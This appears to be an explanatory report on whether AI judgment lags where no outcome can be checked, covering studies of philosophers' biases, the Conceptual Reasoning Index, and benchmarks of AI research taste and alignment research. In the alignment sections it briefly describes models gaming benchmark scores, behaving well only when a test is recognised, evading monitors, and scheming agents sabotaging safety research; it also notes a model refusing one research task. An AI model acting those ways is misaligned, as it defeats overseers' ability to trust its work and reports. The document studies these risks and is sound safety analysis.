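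## Ethics and philosophy: questions with no outcome to check

Policy questions are at least partly about outcomes that people can eventually observe. Many ethical questions, such as what people owe to future generations, have no outcome to check, and people disagree about what would count as feedback on them. Researchers therefore need some other standard of good judgment to find out whether AI judgment lags in ethics.

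### Standards that can replace an outcome

The simplest substitute for an outcome is agreement with experts, but it works badly where experts disagree, as they do about most large questions in philosophy. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 14 questions about leanings in the philosophy of law. Models agreed with people most, 76% to 81% of the time, on the five questions where people agreed most with each other. On the two questions that divided people most, two people gave the same answer only 51% and 53% of the time, and a model and a person did so 48% and 54% of the time. A low score on such a question may mean that the model judges badly, or only that there is no settled answer to match.

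A program can test a model's consistency without experts. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to the claim that fish feel pain, and 40% to the claim that fish feel pain and that it is wrong to kill them. The second claim includes the first, so it can't be more probable, and a program can detect the mistake. Developers could train a model on such checks, but a consistent view can still be mistaken.

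The most promising standard is the quality of individual arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for conceptual questions. Neither experiments nor proofs can settle these questions, but people can still make progress on them by considering arguments.

In one of their examples, Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that people's moral intuitions often depend on more than consequences, or that the theory breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are sensible, that the one about intuitions is more central, and that the one about infinity hardly matters if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

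### Judging well and behaving well

Ethical judgment, the ability to reach sound views on moral questions, is different from ethical conduct. A model can refuse to help with fraud without having anything useful to say about euthanasia. Developers can also improve conduct by training on it directly.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe such an experiment at OpenAI. They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than a model trained with the same computing power but without the extra material on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. Training on health conversations alone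 also improved conduct outside health.

Good conduct therefore seems to transfer much more widely than skill in mathematics. One likely reason is that such tests mostly concern behavior nearly everyone approves of, such as admitting a mistake. Whether a doctor may lie to spare a dying patient distress is a harder question, and a model could pass every test of honesty without getting better at answering it. Jagadeesh and colleagues think society should deliberate about which values AI systems should have, and do not claim to have settled the question.

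The two can overlap. A model that has learned to admit uncertainty will give more useful advice on moral questions, even if its opinions are no better. But skill at moral reasoning doesn't guarantee good conduct, at least in people. *(Philosophical) Disagreements are not Rational*, an online post, cites research by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and others finding that philosophers often show much the same biases as everyone else in everyday matters such as voting, returning library books and common courtesy.

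### Whether philosophers have expert intuitions

If practice without outcomes to check could produce good judgment about philosophical questions, professional philosophers would be the best evidence. They spend years considering difficult cases, and many treat their intuitions about these cases as evidence for or against a theory.

Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, doubt that this practice makes philosophers' intuitions reliable. They considered whether philosophers might have better concepts, better theories or more skill with imaginary cases than other people. They found no good reason in the psychological research on expertise to think that any of these would protect philosophers from the errors that experiments had found in students.

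The philosopher Steve Clarke later went further, arguing that philosophers' intuitions are very unlikely to be accurate. Every field known to have produced accurate intuitions, he argued, offers clear and timely feedback, and philosophy doesn't. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack soon finds out whether she was right, but nobody can directly discover what morality demands. Weinberg and colleagues had concluded only that nobody has shown philosophers to be skilled, which is easier to defend.

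In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) measured whether philosophers' verdicts change for irrelevant reasons. They gave moral puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one puzzle, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, someone can stop the boxcar only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path.

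Of those who read about the diversion first, 24% gave the two acts the same moral rating, compared with 45% of those who read about the push first. The order did not have a detectably smaller effect on philosophers than on other participants.

The wording of a choice mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. In this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% when the same options described how many would die. Among the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

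Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long, but order and wording still affected them as strongly as the other participants. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these puzzles did no better.

The evidence is weaker for general principles. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The share was 62% with one order and 46% with the other. In the later study, the shares were 59% and 62%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

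Other work is slightly more favorable to philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports a study of five possible biases. By a fairly lenient statistical standard, laypeople's judgments were biased in four of the five scenarios and moral philosophers' in three. *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, another Daily Nous post, reports that philosophers are better than psychology students at ignoring what a word usually suggests when the context rules it out. However, they were no less prone to the bias that this skill should prevent.

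### The defense of philosophical expertise

Defenders of philosophical expertise, including Timothy Williamson and Michael Devitt, reply that philosophers can be swayed by irrelevant factors as much as other people and still be better judges overall. Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, supports this with an example from chess. Masters who have just seen an unrelated problem often miss the right solution to the next one, but nobody doubts that they understand chess better than beginners. The comparison shows that such errors don't rule out expertise, but it can't show that philosophers have it, because chess masters prove their skill by winning games and philosophers have no equivalent test.

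Bach also objects to the argument from feedback. The research behind it mostly concerns people who make predictions, such as stock pickers and political forecasters, and who need to learn from how those predictions turn out. A philosopher who tries to explain what knowledge is isn't predicting anything, so the failures of stock pickers may reveal little about philosophers. This is a good reply to Clarke, whose conclusion depends on prediction and philosophy being alike. It is less effective against Weinberg and colleagues, because it weakens the evidence against philosophers' skill but doesn't show that they have it.

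Bach's later paper, *In Defence of Armchair Expertise* (2019), suggests that philosophers might learn from the virtues of theories instead. A good theory is simple and explains many things at once, and philosophers can tell by thinking alone whether a theory has these virtues. If the virtues are signs of truth, noticing them is a kind of feedback.

An AI system could get the same kind of feedback. A developer could train a model on a rubric that rewards simple theories with wide scope. But utilitarianism does very well by these criteria, and its critics think it is simple because it ignores things that matter, such as rights. Whether simplicity is a sign of truth in ethics is itself a philosophical question, so the rubric would favor one side of the debate.

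### Rating an argument without settling the question

Cooper and colleagues' dataset avoids some of this difficulty because its raters judge critiques one at a time. Each entry has a short text defending a position and one or more critiques of it. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is, how successfully it attacks that target, and how clear it is. They then give an overall score.

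One entry concerns the old question of whether a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises. The text argues that it can:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique mistakenly objects that the first premise contains an "ought", when the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9. Another critique points out that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. That is a moral claim, so the premises are not purely factual. The raters gave the second critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

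Careful reading was enough to settle this, without an outcome to check. To find out how often raters agree, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate each of about 50 critiques independently and then discuss their differences for seven to eight hours. The raters were told to change a score only for reasons related to the argument itself. Afterward, their scores were within 0.3 of each other for nearly all of the critiques they had disagreed about. They even agreed about the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion.

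One of the three large disagreements that remained was about how compelling a particular intuition was, and people's intuitions usually match their views on the question itself. The raters found this less of a problem than differences in how they read the texts, but the dataset also covers decision theory, politics and AI safety. The problem could be worse in a dataset limited to ethics, where more arguments end in an appeal to intuition.

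### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

A larger version of this dataset is now the main part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a set of tests that the AI safety organization Redwood Research published with Anthropic in August 2026. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe three parts:

| Part | What the model does | Standard | Size | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
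|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a position | Experts' ratings | 1,461 arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | States probabilities or preferences on related questions | Logical consistency | 567 constraints | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions in decision theory | Fixed answers | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

On each part, random guessing is worth 0 and a perfect result 100. The LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its ceiling is only about 85 because the experts' own ratings are noisy. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore

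0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

DTBench covers decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. It uses puzzles in which a choice reveals something about how a predictor or a copy of the chooser has behaved. In the best-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone.

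Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. In evidential decision theory, the player's choice is evidence about what is in the closed box, so taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. In causal decision theory, the choice can't affect whether the money is already in the box, so taking both always gains an extra $1,000.

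Questions about what each decision theory recommends have definite answers, but the question of which theory is right has none, and philosophers still disagree about it. According to Epoch AI, DTBench includes another 130 questions about models' own attitudes, such as whether they would recommend taking one box, but these don't count toward the score because they have no objectively correct answers.

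### Steady gains and an uneven profile

As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of about two points. Developers have released stronger models since, so the record may now be higher. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of leveling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling on argument ratings in about a year.

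This is strong evidence against any forecast that models will stop improving where nobody can check the answers. The rise also began at about the time developers started to rely heavily on verifiers. But the index doesn't show what caused the rise. Developers were also improving pre-training and reward models, and any of these could have helped.

A finding from the 2025 paper suggests that practice on checkable tasks was not the main cause, at least then. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models that differed mainly in whether the model reasoned at length before rating an argument. Reasoning lowered the error slightly in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one, and most of the changes were too small to mean much. They had expected longer reasoning to help, and their best guess about why it made so little difference was that models learn to reason at length mainly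 from mathematics and coding, and that this training does not carry over to philosophical arguments. The index can't show whether this has changed, because every model ran at its highest reasoning setting.

The forecast that AI judgment will lag behind performance on checkable tasks fares better than a forecast of stagnation. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly, which is close to the ceiling. Guessing would get 40% right, so this is worth about 97 points on the index's scale. If Opus 5 did equally well, its weighted average on the other two parts was

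(73.6 − 0.2 × 97) ÷ 0.8 = 68

against an estimated ceiling of 89. Models are therefore much closer to perfect on the part with fixed answers.

This comparison is only suggestive, because how far models score below a ceiling also depends on how hard the questions are. Harder decision-theory questions would have left more room for improvement. The consistency part also doesn't fit the pattern well. A program can check most of what it measures, but models still score well below its ceiling, perhaps because developers have not trained them on it.

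### How much depends on one researcher

Emery Cooper, the lead author, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so the index mostly measures how closely a model agrees with her. Her colleagues rated some of the same arguments. In the 2025 paper, the ratings of one colleague, Caspar Oesterheld, differed from hers by 0.139 on average, where 0 is a perfect match. Those of GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.208.

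Oesterheld and the other raters work on similar questions and may share many of Cooper's assumptions. In one entry, the text compares choosing an embryo that will be deaf with deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. Many people find this view intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The raters had to decide how heavily to count these objections against the critique, and philosophers from another tradition might have decided differently.

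The style of the dataset's critiques could also give away some of the answers. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that their own long critiques were almost always strong, while critiques written by models were disproportionately weak. A model that recognized who had written a critique could score well without understanding it. The upward trend still means something, since models that do well on the index also tend to do well on other tests, but these problems make it risky to treat a score of 85 as the judgment of an ideal philosopher.

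### When an AI judge is too easily convinced

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tested models on one of philosophy's oldest methods. One person proposes a definition, another describes a case that it gets wrong, and the first revises the definition. In Plato's *Republic*, for example, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying back debts, and Socrates asks whether one should return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad.

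Drucker and Mahowald had models play both roles for 20 concepts, including friend, game and lie. Five people (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) then judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%.

By the usual measure of agreement, Opus seemed to be a reasonable judge. This measure, Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

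kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Opus agreed with the majority of the human raters 68% of the time. Two judges who accepted 32% and 60% of cases at random would agree 46% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.40 using these figures and 0.42 using the full data. It averaged 0.33 between Opus and a single person and 0.27 between two people, so Opus agreed with the philosophers about as well as they agreed with each other.

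But Opus mostly disagreed with people by accepting counterexamples they had rejected. Five people each judged the same 60 counterexamples, giving 96 acceptances and 204 rejections. Opus agreed with 84 of the acceptances (88%), but it also accepted the counterexample in 96 of the 204 cases where a person had rejected it (47%). A model trained with Opus as its judge would often earn a reward for a bad objection.

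One disputed counterexample, in which children play make-believe without fixed rules, was meant to show that a definition of "game" was too narrow. Four of the five philosophers said such play is not a game. Opus accepted the counterexample, partly on the grounds that psychologists and game theorists call such play a game. Opus tended to give long justifications and sometimes appealed to outside authority, while the philosophers more often gave a short intuitive verdict. The philosophers often disagreed, so they may not be right about every case, but it is unlikely that all five were too strict in the same way.

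Repeating the game did not produce better definitions. When models from three companies took turns for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round, and the share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%. Later repairs mostly added exceptions for special cases. Human philosophers have improved their definitions over decades of such exchanges, but Drucker and Mahowald didn't ask people to play the same quick game, so people might also have run out of good ideas. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

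The Conceptual Reasoning Index could easily miss this kind of leniency. A correlation measures whether a model's ratings rise and fall with the experts', and it does not change if the model adds 0.3 to every score. Suppose experts give three critiques 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and a model gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The correlation is perfect, but the model has rated a mediocre objection as fairly good and a decent one as nearly decisive. Cooper and colleagues noticed the problem in 2025. By one common measure of error, only a few leading models came closer to the experts' overall scores than guessing just over 0.3 for every critique would have.

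How much this matters depends on the use. A philosopher who wants to know which of 50 objections to read first needs only a good ranking. But a model working alone has to decide whether an objection is strong enough to justify abandoning a theory, which requires an accurate absolute score.

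## How well models judge and conduct alignment research

A program can score some alignment research within minutes, but experienced researchers disagree about what counts as good in other work. If models judge well mainly where feedback is clean, they should do best on tasks with automatic scores and worst where people's opinions are the only standard. Results from 2026 roughly follow this order, although the tasks also differ in ways other than feedback.

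### Fixing failures that a benchmark can measure

Public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures. A sycophancy benchmark, for example, might count how often a model agrees with a user who is wrong. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten such failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, proposed training methods and data, tested them and tried again. They had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities, which should rule out crude fixes such as training the model to refuse every request.

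Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods outperformed theirs. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap, which is the difference between a model's starting score and the target, while the human researchers closed 20%.

An agent that sees its score after every attempt may learn to raise the score without fixing the problem, for example by training the model on text that resembles the test questions. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also used Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The methods worked in all three checks, which is good evidence that the agents had done more than fit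 the original tests.

But these checks are also tests, so a method could pass them all by teaching a model to behave well only when a conversation looks like a test. This is less of a worry for small models than for leading commercial ones, which are better at recognizing tests. Eight hours is also very short for a research project, so the comparison with people doesn't show that agents would beat what a good team could do in six months.

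An earlier experiment had a similar outcome. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results, and they outperformed human researchers.

Safety researchers sometimes call such problems "number-go-up" tasks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people can delegate them even to AI systems they don't fully trust, because anyone can check the number. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Some questions are also hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety method will keep working on more capable models.

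### Designing experiments with a visible score

A researcher with a fixed goal still has to decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this part of research taste on eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting pre-training data and training a model to resist adversarial prompts. They kept the tasks secret so that solutions would not end up in models' training data.

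The person or model under test only described experiments and read the results. A separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill gave nobody an advantage. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours of real time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts from organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for models to match. The main measure is a ratio:

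compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

The score used is the worse of the two final scores. If an expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123. The multiplier's 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was very probably more efficient than the best experts, but by an uncertain amount. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 also refused to attempt one of the eight.

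The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months. Much of the recent progress therefore seems to be in reaching good results sooner.

The models did not reach these results through original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model compare 540 final submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a truly new component. The experts' submissions had none either, so this weakness isn't specific to AI. Most submissions combined known methods.

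The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was less able to tell progress from luck. This difference could matter more in fields with poorer feedback.

The models rarely cheated. An AI auditor checked every attempt, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed its findings by hand. None of the final submissions from the leading models broke the rules to get a better score. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to how carefully they designed the tasks and instructions, so the result doesn't show that models would cheat as rarely on carelessly designed tasks.

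They also deliberately made the tasks easy to verify. Scoring a submission typically takes less than ten minutes, and the score on practice data predicts the final result well. Nobody had to choose the problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn regard that choice as a significant part of research taste.

### How researchers labeled safety proposals

Choosing a problem means judging a proposal before anyone has carried it out, so there is no result to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the opinions of experienced researchers as the standard.

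They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship program in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer the questions. After several rounds of selection, 45 questions remained, with three proposals each. One proposal is to test whether an AI system becomes better at evading its monitors after observing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays, by comparing the success of attacks with and without this information.

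Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also described their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, whom that researcher had not talked to. The table shows how often the researcher and the other pair preferred the same proposal. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

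| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' first impressions agreed 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. After discussion, agreement across all confidence levels fell slightly. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after, but these figures come from only 70 and 58 comparisons, so chance could easily explain the difference.

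Discussion and confidence may work together because a conversation can fix misreadings, confusion and gaps in knowledge, and researchers who still feel unsure afterward can say so, which removes their judgments from the filtered set. Baig and colleagues had a model classify 129 disagreements from recordings of the discussions. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing.

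Other disagreements are harder to resolve. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Only an experiment could settle many of the factual disagreements, and an experiment might not settle how much novelty should count.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal had appeared in 40 of the original 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs involving 50 proposals. The benchmark covers only choices that a confident researcher found clear, so judging these pairs is probably easier than choosing between two good proposals.

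### The gap between 60% and 77%

The best model on these pairs, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose it 77% of the time.

The human figure is an estimate because most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no outside researcher had rated both. Baig and colleagues took one researcher's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. They think this slightly understates agreement, since people use the scale differently. The figure also depends on which pairs they removed to limit repetition, and removing pairs at random instead gave estimates from 70% to 82%.

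The labels also depend heavily on a few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, much as one person's ratings dominate the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

The model's score is uncertain too. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 92) = 0.60 ± 0.10

or about 50% to 70%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because many pairs share a proposal.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and when that many take a short test, some model will do well by luck. If all 19 guessed independently, the highest score would average about 60%. Other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, but the headline score alone is weak evidence of this.

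The result changes with the kind of pair:

| Pairs | Number | Fable 5, question shown | Fable 5, question hidden | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 74 | 69% | 61% | 76% |
| Same question | 18 | 31% | 47% | 82% |

When Fable 5 could see the questions, it came within seven points of the researchers' accuracy on pairs of ideas from different questions but did worse than guessing on pairs from the same question. The instructions were to judge the quality of each idea rather than how well it answered the question, but models often judged how well it answered the question instead. A classifier labeled 42% of the models' justifications for same-question pairs as relying mainly on fit with the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

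This looks more like a bad habit than an inability to judge research. But there were only 18 such pairs, so a 17-point gain is about three more correct answers. The 69% is also the better of Fable 5's two results on the other pairs.

The gap between models and people may also be smaller than it looks because four proposals appear in ten pairs each. In the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

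Newer models did not clearly do better than older ones. The oldest of the 19, Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025, scored 56%. Among the models released in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so all three scores are compatible with guessing. For the same reason, a score slightly under 50% doesn't show that a model prefers bad proposals.

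### Other standards for a good research idea

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, measures whether a model can recognize a flawed method before anyone spends time and computing power on it. It uses 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and labeled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. At that size, the margin of error for a score near 50% is about three points, compared with ten for 92 pairs. Soundness is also narrower than overall quality, so reviewers may find it easier to agree on.

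The labels have a different weakness. Reviewers score finished papers and can see whether the method worked, so their scores may partly depend on results that a proposal does not contain. A model could then lose points for failing to predict results that even a careful reader could not have known from the proposal.

Other benchmarks use later events instead of opinions as the standard for judging papers. Baig and colleagues note that some use the number of citations a paper gets or how quickly it gets them. Citations provide real feedback, but they arrive late and measure popularity as well as quality. For example, a famous laboratory's paper may attract many more citations than a useful negative result.

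In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models' research proposals with what researchers later published. They gave six models only the literature available in 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. The models often identified the same broad directions as the researchers who published in 2026, but did much worse on concrete approaches. This supports the view that models lack some of the judgment that experienced researchers have. However, similarity to later papers is an imperfect standard, because a good idea that nobody pursued gets no credit.

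People can also judge AI proposals without knowing who wrote them. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI proposals, picked from 40 and lightly edited, in the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship program. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals from a year-old system are weak evidence about current models, but the middling rank shows that AI proposals can seem respectable to experienced researchers even when they are not among the best.

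### Whether feedback explains the contrast

Several Claude models took both main tests, including Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and Opus 5, released in July 2026, so their results can be compared more directly. On four of the tasks with automatic scores, the multiplier rose eightfold, from 0.14 for Opus 4.5 to 1.12 for Opus 5. On the safety proposals, accuracy was 54% for Opus 4.5 and 51% for Opus 5. This pattern fits the forecast, although 92 pairs are too few to detect an improvement of several points.

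Noisy labels are one alternative explanation. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher independently recognizes it with probability r. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

An agreement of 77% implies that r is about 0.87. A perfect judge would score only 87% on the benchmark, because 13% of the labels would be wrong. A model that scores 60% would be right about the better proposal roughly 64% of the time. Noise lowers the scores of both models and people, but it accounts for little of the gap between them. The calculation assumes that researchers make independent mistakes. If they share a bias, they will agree more often than they are right, and a model without that bias will look worse than it is.

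A stronger objection is that the researchers had little time to read the proposals. Each researcher had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals alone, then 60 minutes to discuss them. That is ten minutes per proposal, which is short for deciding how two people should spend four months. The models also reasoned briefly, typically using a few thousand tokens per comparison. More reasoning may help, since Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, but most other models showed no such improvement.

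The comparison also favored the researchers because they could talk to a colleague and the models could not. Baig and colleagues found that, under the same confidence and score-gap requirements, researchers agreed on 59% of pairs from different questions before discussion and 79% after. The 59% figure measures agreement between two sets of first impressions, so it is not directly comparable with a model's score against the final labels. Still, it makes it much less certain that models judge proposals worse than an individual expert does. The evidence better supports the claim that they judge worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals.

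Models may also apply different criteria from researchers. Baig and colleagues asked models separately which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Fable 5's overall preferences correlated strongly with its judgments of importance (0.75) but barely with its judgments of novelty (0.12). The researchers' labels correlated more with Fable 5's judgments of novelty (0.36) than with its judgments of importance (0.23). Fable 5 could apparently recognize some of the novelty that researchers valued, but gave it little weight. Whether this is poor judgment depends on how much novelty should matter, which the labels don't establish.

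Designing experiments and choosing between proposals are different skills. The fairest way to isolate the effect of feedback is to change it while keeping the task the same. Jaffe and Sherburn did this for four of their tasks by telling the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and by removing the practice data and all scores. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057.

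Losing the score therefore cut both models' efficiency by half or slightly more. This comparison is close to a direct test of the forecast, which compares models with their own performance on checkable tasks, and the result supports the forecast. However, four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts did not attempt the harder version, so nobody knows whether they would have lost as much efficiency.

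The same experiment also contains evidence against a simple version of the forecast. Without a visible score, the newer model was about nine times as efficient as the older one, and the improvement was similar with a score. Whatever made the newer model better also helped when it got no feedback on its results.

The models managed partly by building their own test set to replace the missing one, which they did in almost every attempt. Opus 5 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final result badly. Building a good substitute is a useful research skill, but it requires a result to approximate. These tasks had a definite score that the models could not see, whereas a safety proposal may have no agreed score at all.

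The most likely explanation is therefore that having a definite goal matters more to a model's performance than seeing its score while working. This explanation can't be complete, because models have also improved steadily at rating philosophical arguments, where no program can supply the answer. Careful reading is enough to settle many of those ratings, but choosing a research project also requires guesses about experiments that nobody has run.

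Models are getting better at such guesses, at least when the guesses can be checked against a numerical result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and earlier results. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows. A model that predicts results well could rule out some bad proposals without running them, which would help with the human researchers' factual disagreements.

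Researchers could test judgments about safety proposals more directly by carrying the proposals out. The fellowship allows about $15,000 a month for computing, so running all 50 as four-month projects would cost up to 50 × 4 × $15,000 = $3 million in computing alone. Automated researchers could reduce the labor. The experiments would show which methods worked, but people would still have to decide which of two successful projects taught them more about making AI safe.

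## Whether safety research can be handed to such models

Many AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of their safety research. Human safety researchers are scarce and work slowly, so if AI speeds up every kind of research except theirs, they may run out of time. Current models are good at alignment research that has a numerical score and less convincing at choosing between proposals. The plan's safety depends on how much of the work requires judgments that no score can check.

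### False confidence without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan for aligning AI one generation at a time. An AI company first confirms that its current agents aren't scheming. These agents and human researchers then study how to align a more capable successor. They combine the results into a safety assessment, which estimates how likely the successor is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the successor, which helps to assess the next one. People delegate more of the work in each round.

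Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents with no hidden objective could produce an assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong. They leave aside the risk that agents that were already scheming could sabotage the research. They also leave aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the successor, because the company would then at least know it had failed.

The argument's first premise is that assessing safety requires judgments that people often get wrong. Evidence such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity is indirect, so someone has to decide how much each result reveals about the successor model.

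Training on human approval adds to the problem because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's early papers each contain ten mistakes, and reviewers would catch eight. If training eliminates those eight, the papers are much better, but reviewers can no longer find anything wrong with them even though each still contains two mistakes.

Most sciences eventually correct such errors, because other researchers build on a result and find that it fails. Bowkis and colleagues think this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, researchers might not discover that an assessment was too optimistic until after the company has deployed a dangerous system, so agents would have to make the hardest judgments well the first time.

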